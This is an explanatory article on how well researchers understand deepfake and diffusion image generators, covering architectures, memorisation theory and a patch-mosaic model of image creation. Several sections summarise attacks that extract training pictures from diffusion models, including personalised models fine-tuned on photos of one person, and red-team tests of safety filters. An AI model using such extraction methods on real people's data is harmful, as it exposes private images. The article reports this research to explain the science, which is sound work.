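# Do researchers understand deepfake generators well enough to predict or control what they produce?

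## What is a deepfake generator, and what would it mean to understand one?

A deepfake is a realistic synthetic image, video or voice recording, usually of a real person, made with a generative model. A generative model is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, which a computer has tuned on examples until it can produce new data of the same kind, such as new faces after training on faces. *Deepfake Media Generation and Detection in the Generative AI Era* (Croitoru, Hîji and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader definition that also includes fakes of people who do not exist and real recordings altered with AI tools. In 1860 a photographer put Abraham Lincoln's head on John C. Calhoun's body, as Daukantas recounts in *Generating and Detecting Deepfakes*, but the picture was not a deepfake because it was made without a generative model.

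Scientists who study these models often say they do not fully understand what the models have learned. Whether that is true, and whether it matters for controlling deepfakes, depends on the generator and on what counts as understanding it.

One fake may also involve several generators. In 2023 Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, and Matyas Bohacek, a Stanford student, set out to fake a CNN news anchor with the network's cooperation. They used clips of the anchor's voice and a voice-cloning tool to generate a recording of a made-up script. They fed that audio and a cropped video of the anchor's head into an open-source program that redraws the mouth to fit the words. Then they used another model to sharpen the mouth and fill in missing teeth.

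### The main kinds of generator

Many face-swapping programs use autoencoders. An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses a picture into a short code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the picture from that code. In the classic face-swap design, developers train one encoder on photographs of two people and a separate decoder for each person. The code ends up carrying what the two sets of photographs have in common, mostly pose, expression and lighting, while each decoder supplies one person's identity. To swap the faces, the program encodes a frame of the first person and decodes it with the second person's decoder, which produces an image of the second person with the first person's expression.

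A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into a picture, and the discriminator classifies pictures as real or generated. Training adjusts the generator so that the discriminator classifies more of its pictures as real. Once trained, the generator makes a picture in one pass.

Amit Roy-Chowdhury of the University of California, Riverside, told Daukantas that diffusion models have largely overtaken both designs for still images. In training, the software adds random noise ε at some strength σ to a picture x and gives the network the result, y = x + σε. It then adjusts the network to make its estimate of ε as close as possible, and repeats this over many pictures and noise strengths. Subtracting the estimated noise gives an estimate of the clean picture, so the network is called a denoiser. To make a new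 picture, the software starts from pure noise and applies the denoiser many times, removing a little noise each time. *Image Generation Models* (2026) traces the method's rise to the Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models of Ho and colleagues in 2020. Their denoiser was a U-Net, a network that shrinks the picture and then enlarges it again, with attention layers at the coarse 16 × 16 level that let distant parts of the picture affect one another.

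The generators inside chatbots are harder to classify. OpenAI (2025) described the one it built into GPT-4o as autoregressive, unlike the company's older DALL·E, which is a diffusion model. An autoregressive model makes its output piece by piece, each piece depending on the ones before, much as a language model writes a sentence. But GPT-4o's generator may also use diffusion. One of OpenAI's sample pictures shows a whiteboard diagram that runs from tokens (the units a language model works with) through a transformer (the network design behind language models) and a diffusion stage to pixels. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, gave a similar design as the best guess, in which an autoregressive pass makes a rough picture and a diffusion model then starts from that picture instead of from random noise.

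More recent disclosures give less detail. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes the training data in broad terms and the safety checks in some detail, but omits the architecture. On architecture, the model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* states only that the model is based on Gemini 3 Flash and refers readers to that model's card. Outsiders therefore cannot say with confidence even what kind of generator some of the best-known products use. The engineers who built these systems know, but the information is a trade secret. The scientists' claim is about a different gap in understanding, which would remain even if every company published its designs.

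### From prompt to picture

A request to a modern product passes through other systems besides the generator. At OpenAI, language models check the request against the company's policies before anything reaches the image model, and refuse it if it violates them. The chat model also rewrites the prompt automatically. OpenAI's guide for developers gives the example of a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The rewritten version puts the scarf on the otter, which the original left open, and adds the sentence "Both animals are cute and friendly, depicted in a warm, heartwarming style."

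Newer versions also plan an image before rendering it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that adds reasoning, tools and live web search to image generation. Images 2.6 came out on 4 November 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *Images 2.6* (2026). Its "complexity" setting lets developers choose how much the model plans, and OpenAI warns that more planning can introduce unwanted changes.

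OpenAI has not published what happens next, so this section describes the next steps in Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model (anyone can download its trained parameters, run it and modify it) that is popular with researchers. In version 1.4, a text encoder turns the prompt into a table of numbers, with 77 positions and 768 numbers for each. A random number generator fills a second table with noise. The second table is far smaller than the picture because the developers first trained an autoencoder to compress images and then ran the diffusion in the compressed space. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes this approach, which is called latent diffusion. A picture of 512 × 512 pixels in three colours has 786,432 numbers, while its compressed version has 4 × 64 × 64, or 16,384.

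The denoiser then goes to work on the noise, in 50 steps in the set-up of Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*. At every step, layers called cross-attention bring in the encoded prompt, so that the words can influence what appears at each place. The software also exaggerates that influence. It asks for two noise estimates, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and combines them:

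final estimate = e(prompt) + w × [e(prompt) − e(empty)]

The difference in the brackets is the direction in which the prompt shifts the model's prediction, and w, the guidance scale, sets the size of the shift. Tinaz and colleagues found that interventions on the model could rearrange the scene in the early steps and change its style in the middle ones, but could change only small details of texture by the last steps. After the last step, the decoder half of the autoencoder expands the 16,384 numbers into a full picture.

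In OpenAI's product, a separate model trained to reason about policy screens the text and any uploaded images before they reach the generator, then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. This last check would be unnecessary if the earlier ones settled what the picture would contain. OpenAI tested the whole chain with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. With Sunburst, one of the two Images 2.5 models, 1.09% of these prompts produced a violating image that no check stopped. The prompts were deliberately hard, so the figure does not give the rate in ordinary use.

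### What scientists say they do not know

Papers differ in what they say is poorly understood. Tinaz and colleagues call the inner workings of diffusion models "largely a mystery" and attribute this to the models' black-box nature and the long, many-step process. Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), who present a software toolkit for probing image generators in *DreamReader*, write that a minimal change to a prompt can produce a dramatically different picture and that the mechanisms behind this "remain poorly understood". *SAeUron* (2025) makes the narrower claim that detailed interpretation of what specific components of text-to-image models have learned to do "remains limited".

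These sentences come from abstracts, introductions and literature reviews, where researchers have a reason to make the gap in understanding look wide, since their own work is meant to fill some of it. Tinaz and colleagues, for example, call a model's workings a mystery and then extract thousands of nameable concepts from it. Such statements therefore deserve some skepticism. But Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, have no tool to offer, and as theorists who want their field to move on, they have, if anything, an incentive to call old questions closed. They consider the question of why large diffusion models do not simply reproduce their training pictures "largely resolved", but regard what the models learn instead as a deeper question that is still open.

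Researchers can understand one aspect of a deepfake generator without understanding another, so it helps to consider the training recipe, the range of outputs, and the internal computation separately.

Researchers understand how a deepfake generator is trained because they design the procedure. They choose the network, the data, the noise and the quantity that training minimises, and another team with the code and data can repeat the whole process. But they cannot always predict how a training run will go. Marion and Wu, for example, drew the curve they expected before they trained a small diffusion model, of about 92 million parameters, on 2,048 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard research collection. Based on existing theory, they expected the statistical distance between generated and real pictures to shrink steadily until the model began to copy its training set, and then to grow.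 Instead the distance shrank, grew and shrank again, whether they measured it against the training pictures or against pictures the model had never seen. They suspected that the model was learning coarse and fine detail at different speeds, but when they split the error by noise level to check, they found no meaningful pattern. The effect did not appear in their similar experiments on ImageNet, a larger collection. They did find it in another team's published results on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, though that team had not remarked on it. The effect is therefore not confined to one data set, and its cause is still unknown.

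Understanding a trained model's range of outputs means knowing which pictures it can produce and how often it produces each kind. Researchers can learn some of this without examining the model's internals, by generating many pictures and counting, but the measures they use are less reliable than they seem. In Marion and Wu's experiment, the statistical distance between the generated pictures and the training pictures stayed almost equal to the distance between the generated pictures and unseen ones, even as the model shifted from making new pictures to copying its training pictures. The denoising error on unseen pictures can reveal the copying, but it is a poor guide to how good the generated pictures look.

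Most of the "mystery" quotations are about the model's internal computation. A small case gives an idea of what understanding that computation would look like. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examines a diffusion model that learned to do clock arithmetic in pictures. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 makes 2, and the model has to draw the result. The paper traces the calculation through the network, which represents numbers as periodic waves and combines them through trigonometric identities, which amounts to adding angles. With that account, a person can work out on paper which number the model ought to draw. Researchers have no comparable way to work out a generated photograph of a politician at a lectern. They have partial findings about particular features and layers, many of them from sparse autoencoders, which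 are second networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few nameable features.

### Four things one might want to predict

Control depends on prediction, and there too the word covers several tasks:

- A single image. What will this prompt produce, on this run?
- The overall distribution. Across many runs, how often will the model draw a recognisable real person, or a hand with six fingers?
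- A new ability. What will the next model be able to draw that this one cannot?
- People's use. Who will make what with it, and for what purpose?

Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the next. A casino can accurately predict the long-run results of its roulette wheel but not the result of a single spin. Similarly, someone who fully understood a face-swapping network, down to the last parameter, could not have predicted from this that fraudsters would use fake company officials on a video call to persuade a finance worker to transfer $25 million, as Hong Kong police reported in early 2024.

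The single image is the exception, since in one sense it is perfectly predictable. A program computes the seemingly random noise at the start of a run from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same noise. The rest of the run is arithmetic, so the same seed, prompt, model and settings will produce the same picture again, apart from rounding differences between computers. Researchers rely on this. The DreamReader toolkit of Prakash and colleagues, for example, logs the random seeds of every run, together with the model version and the exact intervention, so that others can repeat it. Users of commercial products may not be able to set the seed. The output options that OpenAI lists for its image tool cover size, quality, file format, compression, background and whether to generate or edit, but not the seed. Some of the unpredictability that people see in a chatbot's images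 therefore comes from a product decision rather than a gap in scientific understanding.

Even a deterministic process can be unpredictable if the only way to learn its result is to carry it out. Each of the 50 denoising steps takes the previous step's output and passes it through a network with many millions of parameters. The seed and the prompt fully determine the picture, but nobody has a formula that gives the result without running the steps. Researchers found such a shortcut for a network that does clock arithmetic by working out what it computes, but it is unknown whether one exists for photographs.

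There is evidence for a partial shortcut. Tinaz and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion v1.4 the prompt "Several men walking on the dirt with palm trees in the background" and recorded the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, during the first step. At that point the model's estimate of the final picture shows nothing recognisable. The researchers looked up which concepts were most active at each location, compared them with the objects in the prompt, and marked where they matched closely. The resulting map predicted the layout of the finished scene surprisingly well. Researchers can therefore get a rough layout after about a fiftieth of the work, but it shows only where the men and palms will stand, and they still have to start the run to get it.

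Someone who wants to know what one picture will contain can generate it and look, which is how a filter on finished images works. Developers have a harder problem because they want to know about all the pictures in advance and cannot generate them all. If the seed is a 32-bit number, as it is in some software, a single prompt has about 4.3 billion possible starting points, and generating a picture from each at one per second would take 136 years. Sampling works well for common outcomes and badly for rare ones. If a team generates 10,000 pictures and finds nothing forbidden, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, by the usual statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the sample size, for 95% confidence). For a service that makes a million pictures a day, that rate would mean 300 forbidden pictures daily. The rule also holds only if the test prompts resemble what users will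 type. To do better than sampling, developers would need to understand the model well enough to know where to look.

### Mostly pictures, and mostly open models

Nearly all the evidence on these questions comes from still images, and far fewer researchers have looked inside video and voice generators. Croitoru and colleagues sort deepfake generators by design and medium, and diffusion models and transformers appear in the categories for images, video and speech. These shared designs give only a weak reason to expect findings about images to apply to the other media. A video model also has to keep a face consistent from frame to frame, and a voice model has to get timing and intonation right. Studies of photographs cannot show how models do either.

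Researchers also seldom study the models in the newest products. Tinaz and colleagues worked on Stable Diffusion v1.4, Prakash and colleagues on version 1.5 and SDXL-Turbo, and Marion and Wu on networks they trained themselves on tiny photographs. Researchers need access to a model's activations, which open-weight models provide. Gemini Omni Flash is a commercial generator that produces video with sound. Google's public *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* describes its architecture as a transformer-based model with native support for text, vision, video and audio.

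## Do image generators copy their training pictures or learn something more general?

A diffusion model that met its training objective perfectly could only produce copies of its training pictures. During training, the network learns to recover each picture from a noisy version of it, and a network that had stored all the pictures would do this best. Yet most of the images these models generate don't match any picture in the training data. Researchers therefore need to explain why networks don't meet the objective perfectly and what they learn instead.

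### What perfect training would produce

Suppose someone takes one of n training pictures, x₁ to xₙ, adds noise of strength σ, and hands over only the result, y. The best estimate of the clean picture, meaning the one with the smallest average squared error, is a weighted average of all the training pictures:

D(y) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

wᵢ = exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²) ÷ [the sum of the same expression over all n pictures]

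Here ‖y − xᵢ‖ is the distance between the noisy picture and training picture i. The weights add up to one, and closer pictures get more weight. As the noise falls, the closest picture's advantage grows. The score, which is the direction in which a noisy picture should change to become more probable, follows directly:

score(y) = [D(y) − y] / σ² = [w₁(x₁ − y) + … + wₙ(xₙ − y)] / σ²

So the ideal score is a sum of pulls, one towards each training picture.

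A case with just two training "pictures", each a single number (−1 and +1), shows what happens. If the current value is 0.2 and the noise level is 1, the weight on +1 is about 0.60 and the weight on −1 about 0.40, so the estimate of the clean value is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. This matches the current value, so the value stays where it is. At noise level 0.3, the weight on +1 is 0.99 and the estimate is 0.98. The process is now moving toward the stored point +1, and the remaining steps can only bring the value closer to it.

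Suppose instead that −1 and +1 were two samples from a population spread evenly between them. The right estimate at noise level 0.3 would then be about 0.20, because a clean value of 0.2 is as likely as any other in that range. A model that generalises has to give roughly this second answer, even though its training data support the first.

The two answers would agree only with an impractically large amount of training data. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* that the ideal denoiser copies its training pictures unless their number grows exponentially with the number of values in each picture. Even the tiny colour photographs in CIFAR-10 have 3,072 values each.

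### Copies from real models

Real models sometimes copy their training pictures. In 2022, Somepalli and colleagues showed that Stable Diffusion and other text-to-image models could replicate training content directly. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion, several GANs, and small diffusion models they had trained themselves on CIFAR-10. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes their method. For Stable Diffusion, they targeted the captions of heavily duplicated training pictures. The CIFAR-10 models take no prompt, so the attack on them relied on searching the training set for matches and on having several models trained on different parts of it. That attack recovered 1,280 distinct training pictures.

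The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) reports "over a thousand" extractions of training images from text-to-image models, but that count appears to come from models trained on CIFAR-10, so it doesn't measure how often Stable Diffusion copies its training images.

*Responsible Diffusion* reports a clear correlation between the number of duplicates of a picture in the training set and the success of extraction, and removing duplicates before training reduces copying. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, extracted training pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0, Deep Image Floyd and Midjourney v4 with far less computation than the earlier attack. Some were what he calls template verbatims, which reproduce a training picture largely intact. These copies are easy to miss because an investigator has to find the original and mask part of the picture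 to confirm the match. Webster found that even systems with de-duplicated training sets still generate them.

The wording of training captions also strongly affects copying, according to Somepalli and colleagues, cited in *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024). The formula for the ideal denoiser suggests why. *Beyond Sample Copying* (Kaiser and Kollmann, 2026) points out that when a model works from a prompt or label, the formula averages only the training pictures that fit it. The average therefore covers millions of pictures for a vague prompt, but only one for a caption unique to that picture.

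Small training sets have the same effect, and they are common in deepfake production. Someone who wants pictures of a particular person can train an open-weight model further on a few photographs. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* presents a way to extract training pictures from these personalised models when people have posted them online.

### Limited capacity

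The simplest explanation for why generators usually don't copy is that their networks are too small to store the training data. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, made this idea precise enough to predict the model size at which copying takes over. Their synthetic data consisted of N points drawn from K round clusters, and they built the denoiser from M adjustable clusters. When M equals K, the denoiser can generalise by matching the true clusters, but when M equals N, it can shrink one cluster on to each training point, which turns it into the copying formula above.

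The team then compared two reference denoisers. One uses the true clusters, and the other stores M of the N training points and ignores the rest. The storing denoiser's training error exceeds the unavoidable minimum by an amount proportional to 1 − M/N, so the error falls as M grows. The error of the denoiser with the true clusters does not depend on M. At some size, the storing denoiser therefore achieves a lower training error than the other, and Buchanan and colleagues hypothesised that trained models switch to copying at that size.

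Their theory predicts that copying takes over, meaning that at least half of the outputs are copies, when the number of clusters is a fixed fraction of N, the number of training points. The fraction depends on how much each noise level counts, so they fitted those weights to a set of trained models and tested the result on others. The fitted fraction was four fifths, which puts the switch at about 160 clusters for 200 training points. On average, the predictions missed by one or two clusters. A similar switch appeared when they trained on simple synthetic pictures of clothing silhouettes tinted in random colours, but that comparison was only qualitative.

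Buchanan and colleagues' forecast is unusually accurate for one about generative models, but it relied on their choice of a denoiser whose every parameter has a known meaning. The same forecast can't be made for Stable Diffusion, because nobody can count the "clusters" in it.

Limited capacity also does not explain some experiments with ordinary networks. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, trained U-Nets with about half a billion parameters on as few as 2,048 CIFAR-10 photographs. That is roughly 80 parameters for every number in the training set, more than enough to store it, yet the networks still went through a long phase in which they copied nothing.

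### Limited training time

Favero and colleagues trained these networks for 262,144 steps on sets of 2,048 to 16,384 photographs. At regular intervals they generated 32,768 pictures and checked them for copies. They counted a picture as a copy if its distance to the nearest training picture was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. At first the denoising error fell equally on training pictures and on unseen ones. Then the two errors diverged, and copies began to appear. By the end, copies made up from 1% of the output for the largest training set to 100% for the smaller ones. The step at which the errors diverged was roughly proportional to the number of training photographs. When the team stopped the run with the largest training set at that step, the network produced no copies, and its pictures scored their best on a standard measure of quality and variety.

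Bonnaire and colleagues independently found the same law. They trained a U-Net with about 4 million parameters on sets of 128 to 32,768 celebrity faces from CelebA, reduced to 32 × 32 greyscale pixels. The network needed about 100,000 steps to make good faces, whatever the size of the set. It began copying after about 300 steps per training picture, which is about 300,000 steps for a thousand pictures and 3 million for ten thousand. At the same rate, copying from a set of 100 million pictures would begin after 30 billion steps. This last figure is only an illustration, because the rate depends on the network (doubling its width halved the steps needed both to make good faces and to begin copying), but it shows why a developer with a huge dataset would run out of budget long before the model began to copy.

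Both teams explain the delay by the shape of the ideal score. It has a smooth part, which depends on the kind of picture, and a spiky part, made up of a small zone around each training picture where everything moves towards that picture. Neural networks tend to fit smooth functions first. Favero and colleagues calculated the difference in speed for kernel regression, a simpler learning method that mathematicians can analyse exactly. With n training pictures, the zone around any one of them accounts for only 1/n of the training data, so the time needed to fit it grows at least in proportion to n, while the time needed to fit the smooth part does not depend on n. Bonnaire and colleagues derived the same two time scales for a two-layer network with its first layer frozen.

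This reasoning also suggests why models that otherwise do not copy still reproduce a few training pictures. If a picture appears 1,000 times in the training data, its zone accounts for 1,000 times as much of the data as the zone of a picture that appears once, and training should fit it about 1,000 times sooner. This is an extrapolation from the theory, and Buchanan and colleagues list partial duplication among the cases they have not yet covered, but it is consistent with the results of the extraction attacks.

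Personalised models are at the other extreme, because they are fine-tuned on a small set of pictures, such as twenty photographs of one person. In the experiments on faces, the point at which a model makes good pictures and the point at which it starts copying would coincide at about 330 training pictures. With a smaller set, the model would start copying before its pictures were good. The threshold will be different for a large model that can already generate images, but small sets are still the kind that a network memorises soonest.

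Experiments conflict on whether copying depends on how often a network sees each picture. Bonnaire and colleagues found that larger training sets delayed copying in proportion to their size even when every step used the whole set, so that at any given step all the models had seen each of their pictures equally often. They therefore reject the explanation that a network simply needs to see a picture enough times, which would take more steps with a larger set if the number of pictures per step were fixed. Favero and colleagues likewise found that the number of steps before copying hardly changed between small batches and the full set.

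But Marion and Wu varied the batch size from 16 pictures to 128 and found that the number of training steps before copying began fell in inverse proportion. Each picture had therefore been shown about the same number of times by then, as expected if copying depends on repetition. The experiments differ in several ways, and the three papers do not establish which difference matters. Forecasting when a particular run will start to copy requires knowing whether to count steps or repetitions.

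### The design of the network

Other researchers point to the network's architecture. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues, 2023) compared networks trained on separate sets of pictures. According to Favero and colleagues' summary, networks that were small relative to their data learned the same score function from different sets, while those too large for their data memorised their training pictures. Kadkhodaie and colleagues attribute the general solution to convolution, in which a network applies the same small filters all over a picture. They argue that such networks naturally represent pictures with wave-like patterns that adapt to the shapes in them. Natural photographs suit this representation, so the network can denoise new ones well without having stored anything similar. Kamb and Ganguli likewise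 attribute new pictures to the way convolutional networks work on small patches.

*On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) examined the built-in biases of networks before training. It found further evidence for the wave-like patterns in convolutional U-Nets, but concluded that these patterns describe the networks' biases only loosely. Transformers did not appear to have the patterns. This limits the theory's scope, since some newer generators, including Google's Gemini Omni Flash, are based on transformers. Transformers may have other biases with a similar effect, but the argument from convolution cannot show that they do.

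These three explanations can all be true at once, though no theory yet combines them. Bonnaire and colleagues describe a threshold for the size of the training set, which depends on the network and the data. Above it, the training set is too large for the network to store, and copying never begins, however long training lasts. Below it, the outcome depends on when training stops. Architecture affects both the threshold and the outcome below it, because it determines which functions a network can represent and which it learns easily.

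### What a model learns before it copies

The best evidence that these models learn something general comes from an experiment by Favero and colleagues. They trained two networks on separate sets of 2,048 celebrity pictures, with no picture in both sets, and then started both from identical noise. Before the networks began copying their training pictures, they produced nearly identical faces. Afterwards, their outputs gradually diverged, each moving towards its own training set. The earlier match is hard to explain unless both networks had learned regularities of faces in general. Whether they could combine features in ways that neither set contained is a separate question.

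Despite the agreement, some of the faces lacked overall consistency, and Favero and colleagues built an artificial case to study why. They trained diffusion models on strings of symbols from an invented grammar with rules at several levels, much as a sentence divides into phrases and phrases into words. For one grammar with three levels, the theoretical number of examples needed to learn all the rules was 4,096. A model trained on 256 strings produced valid strings only when it copied them from its training data. Models trained on 4,096 or 16,384 strings produced new strings before they began to copy, and more than 85% of these new strings were valid.

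With a deeper grammar of five levels, the number of examples needed rose to about 10,000, but the team supplied only 1,024. The model learned the lower-level rules but never the top-level ones, so its strings were right in their details but wrong overall until it started copying its training examples. The equivalent in an image would be a face with convincing skin but mismatched halves. Researchers can calculate how much data each level of this grammar requires, but nobody has written down a grammar for photographs.

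Marion and Wu want the field to study what models learn, and they separate two qualities that are both called "generalisation". Novelty means that the pictures are not copies, and fidelity means that they match the distribution of real pictures. Pure noise is perfectly novel but has no fidelity, and the opposite is true of a copied photograph. The theories of copying are mostly about novelty.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 show that image fidelity and copying follow different rules. Researchers varied the training set from 2,048 to 16,384 photographs and the network from 3 million to 201 million parameters. Larger training sets delayed copying and improved the best fidelity the model reached before copying began. Larger networks also improved fidelity, but they started copying sooner. The ratio of network size to data therefore can't explain both results, because any change that made copying start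 sooner should then have made the pictures worse. Smaller batches and higher learning rates (larger adjustments at each step) also improved fidelity. Existing theory does not fully account for this because it describes the end of training, and the improvement came earlier.

The strange training curve described earlier is another sign of this. The theory of copying correctly predicted when copying would begin, but its prediction of how quality would change before then was wrong.

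Marion and Wu's conclusion that the lack of copying is largely explained holds best for a typical picture in a very large dataset. The linear law comes from experiments with at most a few tens of thousands of small pictures, and they acknowledge that they do not know whether all their findings extend to larger models and datasets. This would have been hard to test, because with a large dataset copying does not begin within a training run of practical length. The law also describes averages, so it gives little assurance that a model won't copy a photograph that appears hundreds of times in its data, or a face that is the only subject of a fine-tuning set.

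### Bias towards the training set

In 2026, Kaiser and Kollmann reported that a model can favour its training pictures without reproducing any of them, which they call structural memorisation. They added equal amounts of noise to training pictures and unseen ones, then compared how well diffusion models trained on ImageNet or the CIFAR collections restored each. Every model restored its training pictures better. The gap was widest at intermediate noise levels, and it grew with longer training, larger networks and smaller datasets. With enough training, the models got worse at restoring unseen pictures while they kept improving on training pictures.

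To explain the gap, the researchers analysed a toy denoiser whose inaccuracy they could set by hand. It in effect blurs each training point by an amount δ before applying the ideal formula. In the example with training points at −1 and +1, a current value of 0.2 and a noise level of 0.3, the perfect denoiser estimated 0.98. With δ = 0.5, the estimate drops to 0.29, and the value is no longer trapped at +1. The denoiser produces new outputs because of this error. However, 0.29 is still closer to +1 than the 0.20 that would be right for an evenly filled range, so the training point still biases the estimate even when the denoiser no longer copies it.

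Kaiser and Kollmann then looked for the same bias toward training pictures during generation. At intermediate steps, they compared the model's estimate of the finished picture with the 20 most similar training pictures and the 20 most similar unseen pictures of the same class. Once recognisable features had formed, the estimates were closer to the training pictures than to the unseen ones, a bias that a test for verbatim copies would not detect. Longer training and larger networks increased this bias, although they also made the estimates more similar to real pictures in general.

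Kaiser and Kollmann also divided CIFAR-10 into different numbers of classes and trained a model on each version. The bias grew as the classes became finer, with a wider gap between training and unseen pictures. The formula predicts this if each label leaves fewer pictures to average. They describe text prompts as an extreme case of such labelling, though they tested only models that take class labels.

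Kaiser and Kollmann also cite a 2026 study by Garnier-Brun and colleagues, in which generated samples moved closer to the training data while the error on unseen data was still falling. Even if developers follow the advice to stop training when this error and the training error separate, the output may already lean towards particular training pictures by then. Kaiser and Kollmann do not settle how far such a bias leads to copied pictures or leaks of private data.

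## Can a theory predict which image a model will produce?

For some small networks, a theory can predict individual pictures quite accurately. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) derives a formula that turns a training set and a sample of random noise into a new picture without training any network. Trained networks given the same noise usually produced nearly the same picture. The formula modifies the ideal denoiser, the weighted average that can only reproduce training pictures.

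### Denoising one neighbourhood at a time

The theory rests on two properties of convolutional networks, locality and equivariance. Locality means that the network's estimate for a pixel depends only on the pixels near it. Equivariance means that if the input shifts sideways, the output shifts with it, because the network applies the same filters everywhere. A network with these properties cannot compute the ideal score, which requires comparing the whole noisy picture with every whole training picture. Kamb and Ganguli therefore calculated the best estimate such a network could make.

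With locality alone, the estimate of the clean value at pixel p is

D(y) at p = w₁(p) × x₁(p) + … + wₙ(p) × xₙ(p)

wᵢ(p) = exp(−[distance near p]² / 2σ²) ÷ [the sum of the same expression over all n pictures]

Here xᵢ(p) is the value of training picture i at pixel p, and "distance near p" is the distance between the noisy picture y and training picture i, counting only pixels in the neighbourhood of p. The local score follows from this estimate in the same way as the ideal score.

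The local version differs from the ideal formula only in its weights. The ideal denoiser has one set of weights for the whole picture, so every pixel moves towards the same training picture. The local version has a separate set for each pixel, so the top left corner can move towards one training picture while the bottom right moves towards another.

Equivariance adds patches to the average. The formula now compares the neighbourhood of p with patches from every position in every training picture, so a piece of sky from the top of a photograph can end up at the bottom of a new picture. With equivariance but not locality, the model could only make shifted copies of whole training pictures.

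Kamb and Ganguli also proved that, if the process converges, every pixel in the finished picture has exactly the value at the centre of some training patch, and that the area around the pixel is closer to that patch than to any other in the training set. They call such a picture a locally consistent patch mosaic.

### Sixteen pictures from two

Suppose the training set contains one all-black picture and one all-white picture. Each has four patches that the model denoises independently, and each patch is a single number, −1 for black and +1 for white. Partway through generation, at noise level 0.3, the four values are 0.2, −0.3, 0.1 and −0.4.

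The ideal denoiser compares all four values together with each training picture. Overall they are slightly closer to black, and the formula puts more than 99.9% of the weight on the black picture, so all four patches turn black. The local denoiser calculates the weights for each patch separately. The weight on white is 0.99 for the first patch, 0.001 for the second, 0.90 for the third and nearly zero for the fourth. The result is white, black, white, black, a pattern that matches neither training picture.

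The ideal model can make only 2 pictures from this training set, while the local one can make up to 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. With 100 patches the limit would be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

Real neighbourhoods overlap, which rules out many combinations. Kamb and Ganguli's own version of the example uses neighbourhoods of 3 × 3 pixels, where each pixel must have the majority colour of the nine pixels centred on it. This rule excludes a lone white pixel on a black background but allows a broad white stripe. The number of possible pictures still grows exponentially with picture size.

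### Comparing the formula with trained networks

Kamb and Ganguli trained two kinds of convolutional network, a U-Net and a simpler eight-layer ResNet. The training sets were MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 and a version of CelebA shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. For each combination of network and training set, they drew 100 samples of noise, ran both the formula and the network on each, and compared the results pixel by pixel.

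Their measure of agreement, r², is the share of the pixel variation in one picture that the other accounts for. A value of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the prediction is useless. The table gives the median r² for the local formula and the ideal denoiser.

| Training pictures | ResNet, local formula | ResNet, ideal denoiser | U-Net, local formula | U-Net, ideal denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
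| MNIST | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

The ideal denoiser's scores show how closely a theory can match a model's images without explaining how the model produces new ones. On FashionMNIST, it scores 0.80 against the U-Net, probably because pictures of centred shirts and shoes look alike anyway. The CIFAR-10 results are therefore more impressive than the similar figures for FashionMNIST.

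For most of these comparisons, the best version of the formula includes equivariance with an adjustment for the picture's edges. These networks fill the area beyond the border with zeros, which indicate the position of nearby pixels, so the formula matches edge patches only with edge patches. For the U-Net trained on faces, however, the formula works better without equivariance (0.90 against 0.85). Eyes and mouths appear in similar places throughout CelebA, so position is informative. The U-Net can use the borders to locate any pixel because its neighbourhood can cover the whole picture. The ResNet's neighbourhood is at most 17 × 17 pixels, too small to reach the border from the middle.

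Kamb and Ganguli could not derive one setting in the formula, the size of the neighbourhood, which has to change during generation. They ran each trained network on a separate set of noise samples, tried a range of sizes at every step, and kept the one that best matched the network's estimates. The best size starts large and shrinks to 3 × 3 pixels for the last few steps. They describe this as a single time-dependent parameter, but it is a schedule with one value per step, and they had to train a network before they could measure it. The test therefore shows that the formula can predict new outputs from a network that already exists, but not that anyone could have predicted those outputs before training.

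The formula also offers no shortcut, since it still starts from noise and removes it step by step, in 20 steps in these tests. Its advantage over the network is that a person can inspect every calculation and see which training patches each pixel came from. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues, 2024), which presents a similar theory developed at about the same time, suggests using the patch weights to identify the training pictures that influenced an output, which could matter in copyright disputes.

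### Extra arms and legs

Image generators are known for drawing the wrong number of fingers and limbs. Kamb and Ganguli's networks made similar mistakes on FashionMNIST, producing trousers with three legs, tops with three arms and shoes with two toes. Given the same noise, the formula often produced the same faulty garment.

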